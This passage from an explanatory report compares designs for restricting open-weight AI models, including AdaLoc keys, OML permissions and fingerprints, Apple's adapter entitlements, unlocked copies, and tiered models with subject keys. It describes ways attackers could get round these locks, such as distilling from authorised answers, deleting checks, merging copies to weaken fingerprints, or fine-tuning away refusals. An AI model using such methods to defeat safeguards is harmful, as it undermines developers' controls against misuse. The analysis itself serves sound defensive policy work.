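Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who instead studies the size of the corrections during training. They found that the sizes for marked and unmarked weights overlap too much for the attacker to tell reliably which individual weights are marked. That result doesn't cover either kind of comparison described above.

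### AdaLoc: the key is part of the model

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a method that uses a group of the model's weights as the key. AdaLoc ranks the model's neurons by the total size of their weights and selects the top 5%. The developer saves those neurons' weights as the key and sets them to zero in the copy it distributes. A key holder puts them back to make the model work.

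AdaLoc uses 5% of a model's weights as the key. The key holder adapts the model by training only those weights, so each update is a new version of the key, and the rest of the model stays useless without it. Earlier locks of this kind stopped working when somebody fine-tuned the locked model. In one test, Wang, Ma and colleagues adapted an image classifier from handwritten digits to photographs in ten categories. With three earlier locks, people without the key reached between 80% and 93% accuracy. With AdaLoc they got 10%, the same as guessing, while key holders got 91.3%.

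Training only the key, which was 5% of the weights, often worked about as well as full fine-tuning. On photographs in 100 categories, one model scored 88.9% with key-only training and 87.4% with full fine-tuning. Results on text were more mixed. On a test of sentiment in tweets, one language model scored 66.2% with key-only training, compared with 74.5% with full fine-tuning.

None of these models generated text, and Wang, Ma and colleagues say the key may be less stable in models that do. Teaching a model a new language by changing 5% of its weights would be a much harder test than sorting tweets. A key holder who has the whole model could train all of it, but the update would no longer fit in the key.

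People without the key can't run an AdaLoc model at all, so AdaLoc is also not an adaptation lock in the sense used so far. It suits a company that sends a model to paying customers, but it would be no use to a clinic that hoped to download a free model and perhaps apply for a key later.

The design depends on keeping the key from the customer. Wang, Ma and colleagues propose storing it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. On the devices they discuss, these environments typically have about 10 megabytes of memory, while a 5% key for a language model with 8 billion weights would take up 800 megabytes.

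### OML: permission for every use

With OML, the owner keeps the key, and users have to ask for permission each time they run the model. If x is the user's input, the software computes a short code from it, h(x), and sends that to the owner. The owner combines the code with a secret key, k, and returns a permission:

p = σ(h(x), k)

Here σ is the procedure for making permissions, similar to a digital signature. The model should give a good answer to an input x only if it also receives p, the permission for that input. A permission for one letter doesn't work for the next.

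The difficulty is making the model depend on the permission. A developer could add a line of code that checks p before running the model, but the user has the file and can delete the line. *OML* therefore describes several ways of tying the check more closely to the model:

- The developer can scramble the software so that the check is hard to find. This costs almost nothing to run, but a skilled attacker may still find it.
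- The developer can run the check and the sensitive calculations in a trusted execution environment. This is safer but requires users to have suitable hardware and to trust its manufacturer.
- The developer can encrypt the weights with a method that allows calculations on encrypted numbers. This has the best security proof, but makes the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. A letter that takes ten seconds to write would take between three hours and twelve days.

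Even if the check is perfect, a user who collects enough authorised answers can train a new model to imitate them. A theorem in *OML* gives the number of answers needed, which grows with the complexity of the model and quadruples for each halving of the error. To prevent such copying, the owner has to limit how many answers each user gets, and a large hospital could reach that limit through ordinary work.

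It is unclear whether users could fine-tune such a model. *OML*'s lecture slides list fine-tuning among the freedoms that an open model should offer. But the paper describes released models as "immutable artifacts", and a user can't easily train weights that are scrambled or encrypted.

The version that works today, OML 1.0, doesn't block anyone. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to a secret set of questions, called fingerprints. Companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors then put the secret questions to public services. If a company fails to report a share α of its use and inspectors ask n questions, the chance of catching it is

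1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A company that hides 10% of its use has a 99.5% chance of being caught after inspectors ask 50 questions. About half or more of the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning when the model held up to 2,000 of them, so hosts can adapt the model and inspectors can still recognise it. But inspectors can only question a service they can reach, so they would never catch an attacker who ran the model on a private computer. According to the slides, the owner also can't take access back.

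### Apple's permit for adapters

Apple, whose researchers developed DLR-Lock, also used a permit system in its own products. Its recent phones and computers contain a small language model that app developers can use. In 2025 Apple began letting them train adapters for the model, and its *Foundation Models adapter training* explains how. A developer needed a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory, or a Linux machine with a graphics processor. A simple task required 100 to 1,000 examples, and a complex task more than 5,000. Each adapter was about 160 megabytes.

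Any member of Apple's developer programme who accepted the terms could train an adapter and test it privately. To release an app that used one, the developer had to request a permit from Apple, called an "entitlement". *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Diagnostics*, a guide for programmers, explains that the entitlement has to appear in a signed file that comes with the app. Without the entitlement, the adapter doesn't load on customers' devices.

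With this arrangement, a clinic can keep the training data on its own computer and run the finished app on a phone without a connection. The permit also controls distribution, which arguably matters more than controlling private experiments. But this works only because Apple controls the operating system that runs the model, and a developer that publishes weights for any computer doesn't have that control.

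Apple's control also left developers dependent on its plans. Each adapter worked with only one version of the model, so developers had to retrain their adapters when Apple updated it. In June 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum when the training tools for the next operating system would be released. The reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit* was that Apple was "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Apps that relied on an adapter can't use it on devices with the new system, even if their developers followed Apple's rules.

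Developers can still put a whole model of their own in an app. Apple (2026) promotes a framework called Core AI for running full-scale language models on its devices. A clinic that wanted to run its own fine-tuned model this way would need an open-weight model it could train, so this alternative to Apple's permit works only if someone else publishes a model without a lock.

### An unlocked copy

In the simplest design, the developer publishes the locked model and sends the original weights to approved users, so no key is needed. DLR-Lock and SpecDef have no key of their own, so a developer using either would do this to let a vetted hospital train the model. The hospital would have a locking factor of one, could use its usual tools, and would avoid any loss of speed or accuracy that the lock causes.

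The developer then has to trust every recipient not to leak the weights. A contract can require the hospital to delete the weights when a project ends, but the developer would have to trust the hospital to do it.

Giving each approved user's copy different fingerprints could help, because the developer could then query a leaked model to work out whose copy it was. This would give users a reason to be careful, though it wouldn't undo a leak. To illustrate with invented numbers, if it reduced each user's chance of leaking from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 users would fall from 63% to 10%. However, *OML* warns that people who combine several copies may be able to weaken the fingerprints.

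### Comparing the five designs

| Design | Can the holder adapt the model fully? | Can the developer limit it to one purpose? | Can the developer withdraw it? | What happens if it leaks? | Can the user work offline and in private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private mask | Only partly, in small tests | No | No | Anyone can train as key holders do | Yes |
| AdaLoc key | Nearly, on most small tests; untested for text generation | No | Not for versions already unlocked | Anyone can run and train the whole model | Yes, but not if the key needs an online check |
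| OML permission | Unclear | Only if the owner sees the input | Yes, by refusing further requests | With the owner's key, anyone can create permissions | Not offline; the text can stay private |
| Apple's entitlement | No, adapters only | To one app, not to one kind of training | Yes, and Apple has ended support in OS 27 | An adapter still needs a signed app to run | Yes |
| Unlocked copy | Yes | No | No | Anyone can train the model | Yes |

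The OML row refers to the full design, since OML 1.0 doesn't require permission before use.

A developer can withdraw access only if something it controls, such as its own server or the user's operating system, is involved every time the model runs. A user who can run the model without any of that can also keep using it after the developer withdraws permission. This independence gives a rural clinic with a poor connection, or a health ministry that doesn't want to depend on a foreign company, a reason to prefer a mask or an unlocked copy, but it also gives a developer worried about weapons a reason to offer neither.

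An unlocked copy is better for the user than a mask in almost every way, and a leak of either would be about as bad. A mask also can't be changed for one misbehaving user, because approved users all share it and a new mask requires pretraining a new model. Its main advantage is that approved users and the public can use the same model file.

### A key for one subject

A mask limits who can train the model but not what they train it to do. If a developer gives the clinic a mask so that it can improve its letters, the clinic can use the same mask to remove the model's refusals. So could an employee who takes a copy home. Whoever vets applicants can ask how they plan to use the mask, but the mask can't restrict them to that use.

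*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a method that gives users in different roles different keys to one fine-tuned model. If a user has no valid key, extra software scrambles the model's internal numbers just before the model chooses a word. The method worked on models with 1 to 3 billion weights, but a user who holds the weights could presumably run the model without the extra software.

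*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes tiered language models, which have the restriction built into the weights themselves. The public uses the weights as published. The key is a list of swaps that move about 5% of the weights to different places in the model, and the rearranged model has an extra ability.

The developer has to pretrain both arrangements together. The 5% of weights learn only from the rearranged version, so the public version learns to rely on the other weights. The developer then trains the 5% on restricted material and penalises any change in the public version's answers. Pretraining takes about 5% more computation if the developer trains the rearranged version at every twentieth step.

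In tests on models with 180 million and 650 million weights, the key unlocked Spanish, instruction following or 400 invented biographies, depending on the test. The public version recalled none of the biographies, and fine-tuning it on half of them for 100 passes revealed nothing about the other half. A partial key was almost useless until it contained more than 90% of the swaps. A model can also have several keys. One model had keys for German, Turkish and Spanish, though each higher key also unlocked the abilities below it.

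A developer could use this to give a vaccine group a key to virology while everyone else used the public version. The clinic and the language charity could fine-tune that version without asking anyone, because the method doesn't obstruct training. In the biography test, the public version learned the half it was shown about as quickly as an ordinary model did.

That also limits the protection, because an attacker with enough virology text could teach the public version what the key unlocks, just as cheap fine-tuning undid the filters on protein models. El Feghali and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, tried only three kinds of attack and offer no proof of security. They also found that restricted training leaves traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves, but not where it moves them.

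The key unlocks a whole subject, whatever the user's purpose, so the vaccine group and an attacker would need the same one. The developer also has to put each ability into the model in advance, which it could do for virology but not for the abbreviations in one clinic's notes.
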